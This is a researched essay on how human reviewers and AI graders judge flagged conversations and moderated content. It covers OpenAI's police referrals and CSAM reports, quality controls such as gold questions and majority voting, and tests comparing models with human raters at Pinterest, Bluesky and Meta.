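Reading half a million conversations at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or 174 reviewers working 480 hours each in the quarter. At two minutes each, it would take 35 reviewers. A small team would have to read very fast or use software that flags far fewer people.

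OpenAI's actual number of referrals is much lower than any in the table. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's first such figure. Among the 500 million users assumed in the example, 200 referrals would be one per 2.5 million. Even if every referral was mistaken, there would probably be only hundreds of false alarms, which limits their harm. But a low count is just as consistent with staff missing many dangerous users as with there being few to find.

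OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news reports. According to Rijo, one was about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly wrote to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

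The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, a man spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of things he typed to a chatbot. The lawyer's point about the replies matters in either case. If the chatbot had written the chapter outline in the earlier thriller example, an investigator who received only the user's messages would never see it.

Escalation staff will probably hear more about the attackers they miss than about the harmless people they report. A missed attacker can lead to lawsuits and a public apology, while a harmless person whom the police quietly question may never find out who reported them. After Tumbler Ridge, this gives staff a strong reason to refer doubtful cases, whether or not the referrals make anyone safer.

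### A duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law removes this choice for apparent child exploitation. Companies must report it to the CyberTipline, as the news report *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains, so a reviewer who finds such material doesn't have to decide whether anyone is in imminent danger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports, reviews them and forwards them to the police.

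OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports under the duty for the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the company's quarterly number of police referrals for violence.

OpenAI's child safety report for 2025 notes that the company may send several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that it counts supplementary reports too, so the total of 126,597 reports is not a count of offenders. The roughly 80-fold increase in a year doesn't necessarily mean more abuse either, since better detection or a change in the company's criteria can raise the count even if users behave as before. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced support for police investigators and another detection tool, which may raise the number again.

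The counts are weak evidence of usefulness because they don't show how many reports helped the police find a child or an offender, or how many the investigators had to set aside. A company can fully comply with the law even if the police can't use any of the reports it sends.

Staff still use some discretion in deciding whether material is "apparent" exploitation. OpenAI also reports child endangerment as well as images, and endangerment may take more interpretation to identify. The company also chooses how thoroughly to search for such material. NCMEC and the police do the rest of the sorting, much as Pääkkönen and colleagues would expect when a rule removes discretion from one part of a process.

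A similar duty would work less well for threats of violence. Software can recognize a known abuse image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list, and the image is illegal whatever the user meant by it. But a description of a shooting might come from a novelist, a frightened student or a future attacker. If the law required a report for every conversation software flagged, the company in the illustrative example would send the police 500,450 reports in a quarter. Officers would have to find the 450 dangerous users while knowing less about the conversations than the company's reviewers.

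### What OpenAI has not disclosed about its reviewers

OpenAI says small teams review threats and Trusted Contact alerts. Its public statements on referrals don't say how many reviewers there are, how many flags each one reads in a day, how much time they have to review each flag, or how often two of them would make the same decision. OpenAI does publish data on its moderation in the EU, but its *Transparency Report 2025* covers a calendar year that ended before the Tumbler Ridge attack and the first published count of police referrals.

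Error rates would be difficult to calculate even with full access to the company's records. When the police investigate someone and find nothing, the referral may have been a false alarm, or their visit may have stopped a plan. A decision to dismiss a flag looks correct until something happens. The company would need the police to report what they found after each referral, and it would need to follow up a sample of the people it had decided were harmless, which would seriously intrude on their privacy.

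OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to reporting bans, referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically, and that it will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful". The lawsuits could reveal more about the June 2025 decision, since American courts can order companies to hand over chat logs and internal messages.

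## Controls used in AI review and the evidence for them

A company that wants its reviewers' decisions to match its stated values can rewrite their rules, check their answers, change their working conditions, listen to them, or hand some of their work to a model. Each control addresses only some of the reasons decisions drift from those values. A clearer rule does little for a reviewer who has no time to read it, for example, and giving reviewers more time doesn't help much if their answer key is wrong. Researchers have tested some of these controls on people who label or review content, but the case for others rests on results from different jobs or on common practice.

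| Control | Cause of drift it addresses | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | Vague instructions | Randomized trial with image labelers |
| Worked precedents | Cases the rules don't settle | Tests on AI models; common practice for people |
| Published specifications | Reviewers guessing what the company wants | Common practice |
| Separate ratings | Raters weighing qualities differently | Argument and common practice |
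| Gold questions | Carelessness and misunderstanding | Study of people rating chatbot answers |
| Senior audits | Mistakes in real cases | Common practice; mixed results in public agencies |
| Several reviewers per case | One-off mistakes | Measurements of professional content reviewers |
| Longer time allowances | Haste | Analogy with patent examiners |
| Accuracy bonus | Lack of effort | Randomized trial with image labelers |
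| Hourly pay | Pay that rewards speed | Workers' accounts and the history of piecework |
| Skipping or marking undecided | Guessing | Workers' accounts |
| Appeals | Mistakes that users notice | Platforms' reversal figures |
| Structured discussion | Different readings of one rule | Analogy with food inspectors |
| A way to get rules changed | Faulty rules | Practice at one platform |
| AI graders | Fatigue, slow retraining and cost | Comparisons with human reviewers |

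### Precise rules and worked precedents

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because the officer has to decide what counts as excessive. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested the difference on 307 people from an online labor platform. Each person looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user could get in.

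One group received only the standard that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. Another received precise rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 centimeters, and a handrail on any ramp. A third received incomplete rules, without the height limit and the handrail. The group with the standard labeled 74.9% of the images correctly, the group with incomplete rules 76.8%, and the group with precise rules 85.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the height limit and the handrail.

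One of the researchers wrote the answer key by applying the precise rules. Someone in the first group who thought a gentle ramp was usable without a handrail would lose a point, though their instructions didn't mention handrails. Some of the 11-point gain may come from knowing the rules behind the key rather than judging entrances better. Closer agreement with the key is what the company wants if raters are there to apply the designers' judgement, the first of Coyne's roles. But if their ratings are meant as evidence of what wheelchair users can manage, the handrail rule could make the data worse.

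Precise rules also work better for entrances than for conversations, because a rule-writer can set a maximum height for a doorstep but can't set a similar limit on the amount of operational detail in a thriller.

One way to deal with such cases is to keep worked precedents, which record a past case, the decision and the reason for it. A precedent for the thriller scene might record that reviewers preferred the vaguer version because a reader could have followed the steps in the other. The next reviewer can check whether a new scene resembles the old one in the way that mattered. Precedents fail when they contradict each other, when nobody has time to search them, or when reviewers apply them based on a superficial feature and, for example, mark down every story that mentions a phone.

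A 2026 experiment compared rules with precedents, but on AI models. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models either the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky or examples of past decisions. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 1,000 random posts, the best model scored 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with examples. Using examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much for the commercial models. Adding specific instructions on what each label covers and excludes also helped. The models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%.

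It is unclear whether human reviewers would also do equally well with a written policy or with example cases. A model can read all 3,000 words of Bluesky's policy before every decision, which no human reviewer could do, so people might benefit more from a few memorable cases.

### Published specifications and separate ratings

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that set out how the companies want their models to behave, including what a model should do when two aims conflict. Raters can work from a document like this instead of guessing what the client wants, and outsiders can check the model's behavior against it.

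A specification can still fail if contractors work from a separate protocol that keeps changing. Publishing the specification helps most when the company also dates each version and tells raters which one applies.

Separate ratings address a different problem. When a rater gives one overall preference, nobody can see how they weighed one quality against another. Imagine that a rater would give scene A 8 out of 10 for writing and 3 for safety, and scene B 6 for writing and 7 for safety. If w is the weight the rater puts on writing, they will prefer A only if:

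8w + 3(1 − w) > 6w + 7(1 − w), which means w > 2/3

Two raters who agree completely about both scenes will therefore choose differently if one gives writing a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.7. If the company collects the two scores separately, it can see that the raters agree, and it can set the weight itself.

This moves a decision about values from the rater to the company, where someone has to pick w. An engineer who picks it for convenience may have more influence than any rater. Separate scores also take longer to give, and a rater who dislikes an answer may mark it down on every quality. Companies already use this design to some extent. The Peking University dataset that Buyl and colleagues analyzed records preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

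### Gold questions and audits

Gold questions, which have answers the company has already approved, catch reviewers who are careless or have misunderstood the guidelines. The company can also use them to measure how often a whole team gets a particular rule wrong.

A small set of gold questions is a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose a company wants to keep raters who are right 90% of the time and remove those who are right 75% of the time. If it asks 20 gold questions and requires 17 correct answers, it will wrongly remove 13% of the good raters and keep 23% of the poor ones. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 83, those errors fall to about 1% and 4%.

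The quality of the answer key matters as much as the number of questions. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the image-sharing platform's "golden set", a collection of items labelled by specialists in each policy area, who also settle disputed cases. Software looks for items unlike those already in the set and sends them to the specialists, so that the set doesn't fill up with familiar cases.

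Pinterest uses the set to check reviewers' answers and also measures how often reviewers agree with each other. Distinguishing two kinds of problem takes both measures. When reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding, so the company retrains them on that rule. Low agreement among reviewers triggers a review, because the policy may be ambiguous or the training poor.

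Many companies that commission ratings use much weaker checks. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who post data tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These clients often judged workers' ability by improvised qualification tests, which the researchers consider neither reliable nor valid. The interviews are better evidence of how clients choose their checks than of how many good workers those checks exclude.

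Audits cover cases that gold questions can't, because a senior reviewer rechecks a random sample of real decisions from the queue. The auditor should judge each case before seeing the first reviewer's answer, or they may go along with it. The sample should also include cases that reviewers passed, since an audit of removals alone can't find missed violations. Even a well-designed sample is not enough if errors embarrass the people who count them, as they did at the veterans' appeals board.

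AI can do some of this checking. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research survey, describes models that read a moderator's written decision and look for vague reasoning, misunderstood content or an unprofessional tone. Such a model might catch a careless explanation but miss a wrong decision that is explained fluently.

### When a second and third opinion help

Asking several people to judge the same item protects against one-off mistakes. If three raters each make an error 25% of the time, independently of each other, the majority will be wrong only when at least two of them are:

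majority error = 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16%

The majority error is 16% only if the three reviewers make their errors independently, but the company pays for three ratings either way. If all three use the same shortcut, they will be wrong about the same items and the majority error stays at 25%. If they use the shortcut on half of the items and judge the rest independently, the error is about 20%.

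A company can save money by asking for a third rating only when the first two differ. The majority error is still 16%, because a third rater can't outvote two who agree. Independent raters with these error rates disagree on 37.5% of items, so the average number of ratings per item falls from 3 to about 2.4. But if the raters share a shortcut, they never disagree, so the number falls to 2 and the check no longer catches their errors.

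Pinterest found that a majority of three professional reviewers was right 3.6 percentage points more often than one reviewer working alone on its golden set for adult content. Three independent reviewers would achieve that gain if each were wrong only about 4% of the time. If Pinterest's reviewers are wrong more often than that, many of their mistakes must overlap. Tian and colleagues published only the differences between reviewers, not their error rates, so the reviewers may be that accurate or their mistakes may overlap.

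A company that knows its own error rates could do the same calculation. If three reviewers are each wrong 25% of the time and their majority vote is wrong 23% of the time, adding a fourth and fifth is probably a waste of money. The company would do better to find out what the reviewers have in common, such as a time limit or a training session.

### Time limits, pay and undecided cases

Companies often set a time limit from the average time a task takes. Even when the average is right, a strict limit for each case can cause mistakes. Suppose three cases need 5 minutes of careful work each and a fourth needs 45, for an average of 15. If the timer stops the reviewer at 15 minutes on each case, they will have ten minutes to spare on each easy one and will have to guess on the hard one. If they can divide the hour as they like, they can finish all four properly for the same wages.

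A shared allowance like this requires paying reviewers by the hour, since otherwise long cases cost them money. It also requires some trust, because a slow reviewer can always say that the cases were hard. The evidence that more time would improve decisions comes mainly from the patent office. In the entrance trial, which had no time limit, people with precise rules spent 15% longer on each image than people with the standard. This suggests that clearer rules take longer to apply, so a company that makes its guidelines more detailed without changing the timer may lose some of the benefit.

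The same trial tested an accuracy bonus by offering half of the participants an extra £3, on top of £4.50, if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. The bonus raised average accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, from 78.2% to 80.1%. The improvement was statistically clear only among people with precise rules, who reached about 87%. A likely reason is that trying harder doesn't help much if the instructions leave out what the client wants.

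The people who could earn the bonus also took 27% longer per image, so the bonus seems to have made them more careful. A tight timer would have prevented that. The bonus was also harder to earn with vague instructions. At the average accuracy for each kind of instruction, a person given the vague standard had about a 53% chance of earning it, and a person given precise rules had about an 84% chance. When a company pays for accuracy but writes a poor guideline, its workers therefore lose some bonuses because of the guideline's faults.

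Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing if the company also pays for time beyond its target. It doesn't make workers careful, and they may work more slowly than they need to.

Reviewers also need an option for cases they can't judge. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and a reviewer gets 95% of those right but only 55% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 87%. If the reviewer can mark the hard cases as undecided and pass them to a specialist who gets 85% of them right, accuracy rises to 93%, though the specialist has to handle one case in five.

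Letting reviewers mark a case undecided works only if they can recognize hard cases and lose nothing by passing them on. People will guess if an undecided case earns no pay or lowers their score. But if it earns the same as a decision and takes no effort, some will mark everything undecided. Asking reviewers for a sentence on what made the case difficult would discourage this and show the company which rules are unclear. Google instead made it harder to pass on tasks when it stopped letting Gemini raters skip specialized ones.

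### Appeals, discussion and changes to the rules

Most controls carry instructions from the company down to its reviewers. Appeals, discussion and rule-change requests carry information back up.

Appeals correct some mistakes, and the platforms' figures show that many succeed. But they work only for people who know about a decision and can challenge it. A banned user can appeal, but someone who asks an AI for a thriller and gets a blander one because of how raters voted won't know a decision was made. People who appeal also differ from those who don't, so a company that learns only from appeals gets a biased view of its mistakes. It can correct for this by rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

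Companies can also learn more from a reversal if they record why it happened. The first reviewer may have misread the post, the rule may be unclear, or the user may have supplied new information. Retraining helps only when the reviewer misread the post, and companies should refer unclear rules to the people who write them.

Structured discussion is meant for reviewers who interpret the same rule differently. Each reviewer writes down a decision and a reason before the meeting, so nobody can just follow the most forceful colleague. They discuss their reasons, then decide again in private, and somebody records the result as a precedent. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings seem to have lacked the private second vote. The strongest evidence for discussion is the trial with food inspectors in King County.

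Discussion won't help if everyone agrees that the rule is bad. To get it changed, reviewers need someone with authority to read their reports and reply. Rothschild and colleagues argue that data workers are often the first to notice problems in a dataset, such as missing groups, but that clients have discouraged them from speaking up. On platforms where clients can reject work without paying for it, workers have good reason not to tell a client that a task is badly designed.

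Pinterest has a procedure that could serve as a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists examine widely viewed items that keep turning up as apparent violations and classify each one as a sign of an ambiguous policy, a new kind of threat or a labeling mistake. Ambiguous cases lead to a clearer policy. Because the specialists start this process, it doesn't show that an ordinary reviewer's complaint would get the same attention.

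When a rule changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the golden set under the new version and compare the two sets of labels. If 8% of items move from allowed to forbidden, the policy team knows before reviewers start enforcing the rule. Pinterest also records the policy version used for each label, so engineers can tell old-rule labels from new-rule ones.

### Automation and the people who design it

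An AI grader does not get tired, and a company can change its instructions in seconds. Tian and colleagues argue that a model's decisions are therefore easier to improve than those of a large human workforce, which is slow and expensive to retrain.

Researchers in public administration have long debated what happens to discretion when software replaces frontline staff. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that large agencies were changing from street-level bureaucracies into "system-level bureaucracies". In some areas, they said, frontline officials had disappeared, and system designers, legal experts and analysts had become the most important people.

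In the speeding example, an officer who ignores drivers below 57 uses discretion one car at a time. If a camera replaces the officer, someone still has to decide whether it should respond at 51 or 57. That person may never see a driver, but their choice applies to every car.

The shift to system-level bureaucracy may be less complete than Bovens and Zouridis expected. *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology* (Luo, 2024), a master's thesis reviewing research on how officials use technology, found limited evidence of a full shift. It concluded that technology changes and sometimes hides officials' discretion without eliminating it. Large agencies that process many similar cases seem able to move further in this direction than those that depend on human judgement.

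Pinterest's tests provide unusually clear evidence that some discretion passes to the people who set up an AI grader. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same policy area with two prompts, one that aimed to avoid wrongly flagging acceptable content and one that aimed for a balance. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with one human reviewer.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Violations found | Acceptable items wrongly flagged |
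|---|---|---|
| Avoid wrong flags | 10.3 fewer | 0.5 fewer |
| Balanced | 13.5 more | 16.5 more |

The second prompt would catch about 24 more of every 100 violations than the first, but it would also wrongly flag 17 more of every 100 acceptable items. A team of human reviewers would have to become much stricter all at once to have the same effect. One engineer can change a model's prompt in an afternoon, possibly without anyone outside the company noticing.

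A prompt-writer doesn't fully control how a model applies the rules. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to name the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. One model never cited 50% of the 177 rules, and the other never cited 48%. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, one might cite the definition of rudeness and call a post rude, while the other might cite an exception and let it stand. The models resemble the caseworkers who had too many regulations to apply them all, and the results are consistent with Buyl and colleagues' finding that models rank principles differently. However, the rules a model cites may not be the ones that produced its decision, so they are only a rough guide to its discretion.

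Bovens and Zouridis's account therefore needs extending to cover AI review. Some discretion moves to the people who write the prompt, and some to the model's training, which may settle matters that nobody deliberately decided.

### Testing whether a model can replace raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that a company can use to decide whether an AI grader is good enough. The test compares the model with individual human raters. High agreement with people is not sufficient evidence, because people also disagree with each other.

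At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others. A tie counts as a success for both. The model beats the rater if there is good statistical evidence that:

model's success rate > rater's success rate − ε

The allowance ε accounts for a model being cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple comparisons.

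Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as one rater 80 times, and the rater does at least as well as the model 85 times. With an allowance of 0.2, the model still wins clearly, because its shortfall of 5 points is well inside the 20 allowed. With an allowance of 0.1, the model loses because the evidence is too weak to show that the shortfall is within the limit. A model can therefore pass against experts even if it agrees with their colleagues somewhat less well than the experts do, because the test treats that loss as acceptable for the price.

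Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. MT-Bench is the closest of the ten to ordinary preference rating, so the failure matters here. Results also varied within a dataset. When the task was to judge emotional support for young queer people, all the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects.

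Those models are now old, and the test required the same people to label every item, which rarely happens on a platform with thousands of raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random panel of ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the model's, and measures whether agreement falls. It normally allows disagreement to grow by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.56.

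The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. Success depended mainly on the task. In many of the successful cases, adding the model increased agreement. Around 100 items were often enough, so it is practical for a company to run the test before it replaces anyone.

Both tests measure closeness to other raters, which is a weakness for a company worried about drift. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always predicts the majority vote is ideal under their test. If hurried raters all prefer the longer answer, a model that also picks the longer answer will get a perfect score, while one that assesses the answers carefully may fail. The tests suit a company that wants to know what raters collectively think, but a company that wants its written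 policy enforced should compare both the raters and the model with an expert golden set, as Pinterest does.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test based on raters' collective opinion while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. They suggest running the test separately within each group.

This weakness matters more when a company trains the grader on its own raters' work. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a September 2025 WIRED report on internal documents from GlobalLogic, which had just dismissed about 200 raters. The documents suggest the company was using its raters to train a Google system to rate answers automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters. They don't prove that the system worked or that it caused the dismissals.

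A grader trained on ratings made under a 15-minute timer could repeat the raters' shortcuts long after the timer was removed. It would then look excellent when compared with the same raters. To find the problem, the company would need new answers from people who had enough time, and would have to collect them before the experienced raters left.

### AI and human reviewers under the same rules

In the most direct comparison, published by Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues tested models against one trained professional reviewer in two policy areas, using specialists' labels as the correct answers. The figures are differences in F1, in percentage points.

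| Who decides | Policy area A | Policy area B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | −1.8 | −0.6 |

The best single model did slightly better than one person, but a panel of three people did better than any model. A majority vote of the three models did worse than Gemini alone, so combining a strong grader with weaker ones can lower quality. Newer models have since replaced all three and may have closed the gap with the human panel.

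Pinterest now uses models instead of three-person panels to estimate how much forbidden content its users see. This cut labeling costs more than 30-fold. Pinterest doesn't use these labels to remove posts, so a mistake affects only the estimate. It keeps testing the models on new items to find out whether they can handle new kinds of content, and retests them on old items to detect technical faults.

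On Bluesky, models did far better than the platform's existing moderation, which combines software and human moderators. The best model scored an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's moderation. Bluesky wrongly flagged no posts in the sample but caught only 12% of violations. The best model caught 67%, but 45% of its flags were wrong.

This is weak evidence that models judge better than people. The researchers showed the models every post in the sample, while Bluesky's moderators can't have read most of the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected in ten months. The researchers judged that only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, so a few difficult posts could change the scores noticeably. They also based the correct answers on their own reading of Bluesky's policy. A platform that cares most about never removing a post that follows the rules might prefer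 its old system.

Meta is making the largest switch to AI review. In March 2026, it announced that it would cut back on outside moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). Meta told RTÉ that AI suits repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. People will still oversee the systems and handle the most serious decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police (MediaPost, *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*).

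*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues for keeping people in more of the process, because moderation needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, and AI "can only look backward". That last claim is too strong about applying rules, since a model can apply a rule written the same day, but it is more convincing about making them. A model could have enforced either version of Facebook's rule on breastfeeding photographs, but the mothers' protest persuaded the company to change it.

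Meta reports that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes interviews in which Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that wrong removals have become harder to fix. Some teams have shrunk to half their former size. Meta rejects the claim that its moderation doesn't work, and people can still appeal.

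Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can improve while some users get worse decisions. If people are equally accurate in every language, and AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do in the languages that account for 90% of decisions but 50% more in the rest, total mistakes still fall by 13%. Meta could settle the question by publishing the comparison for each language, along with the number of wrong removals its remaining staff correct.
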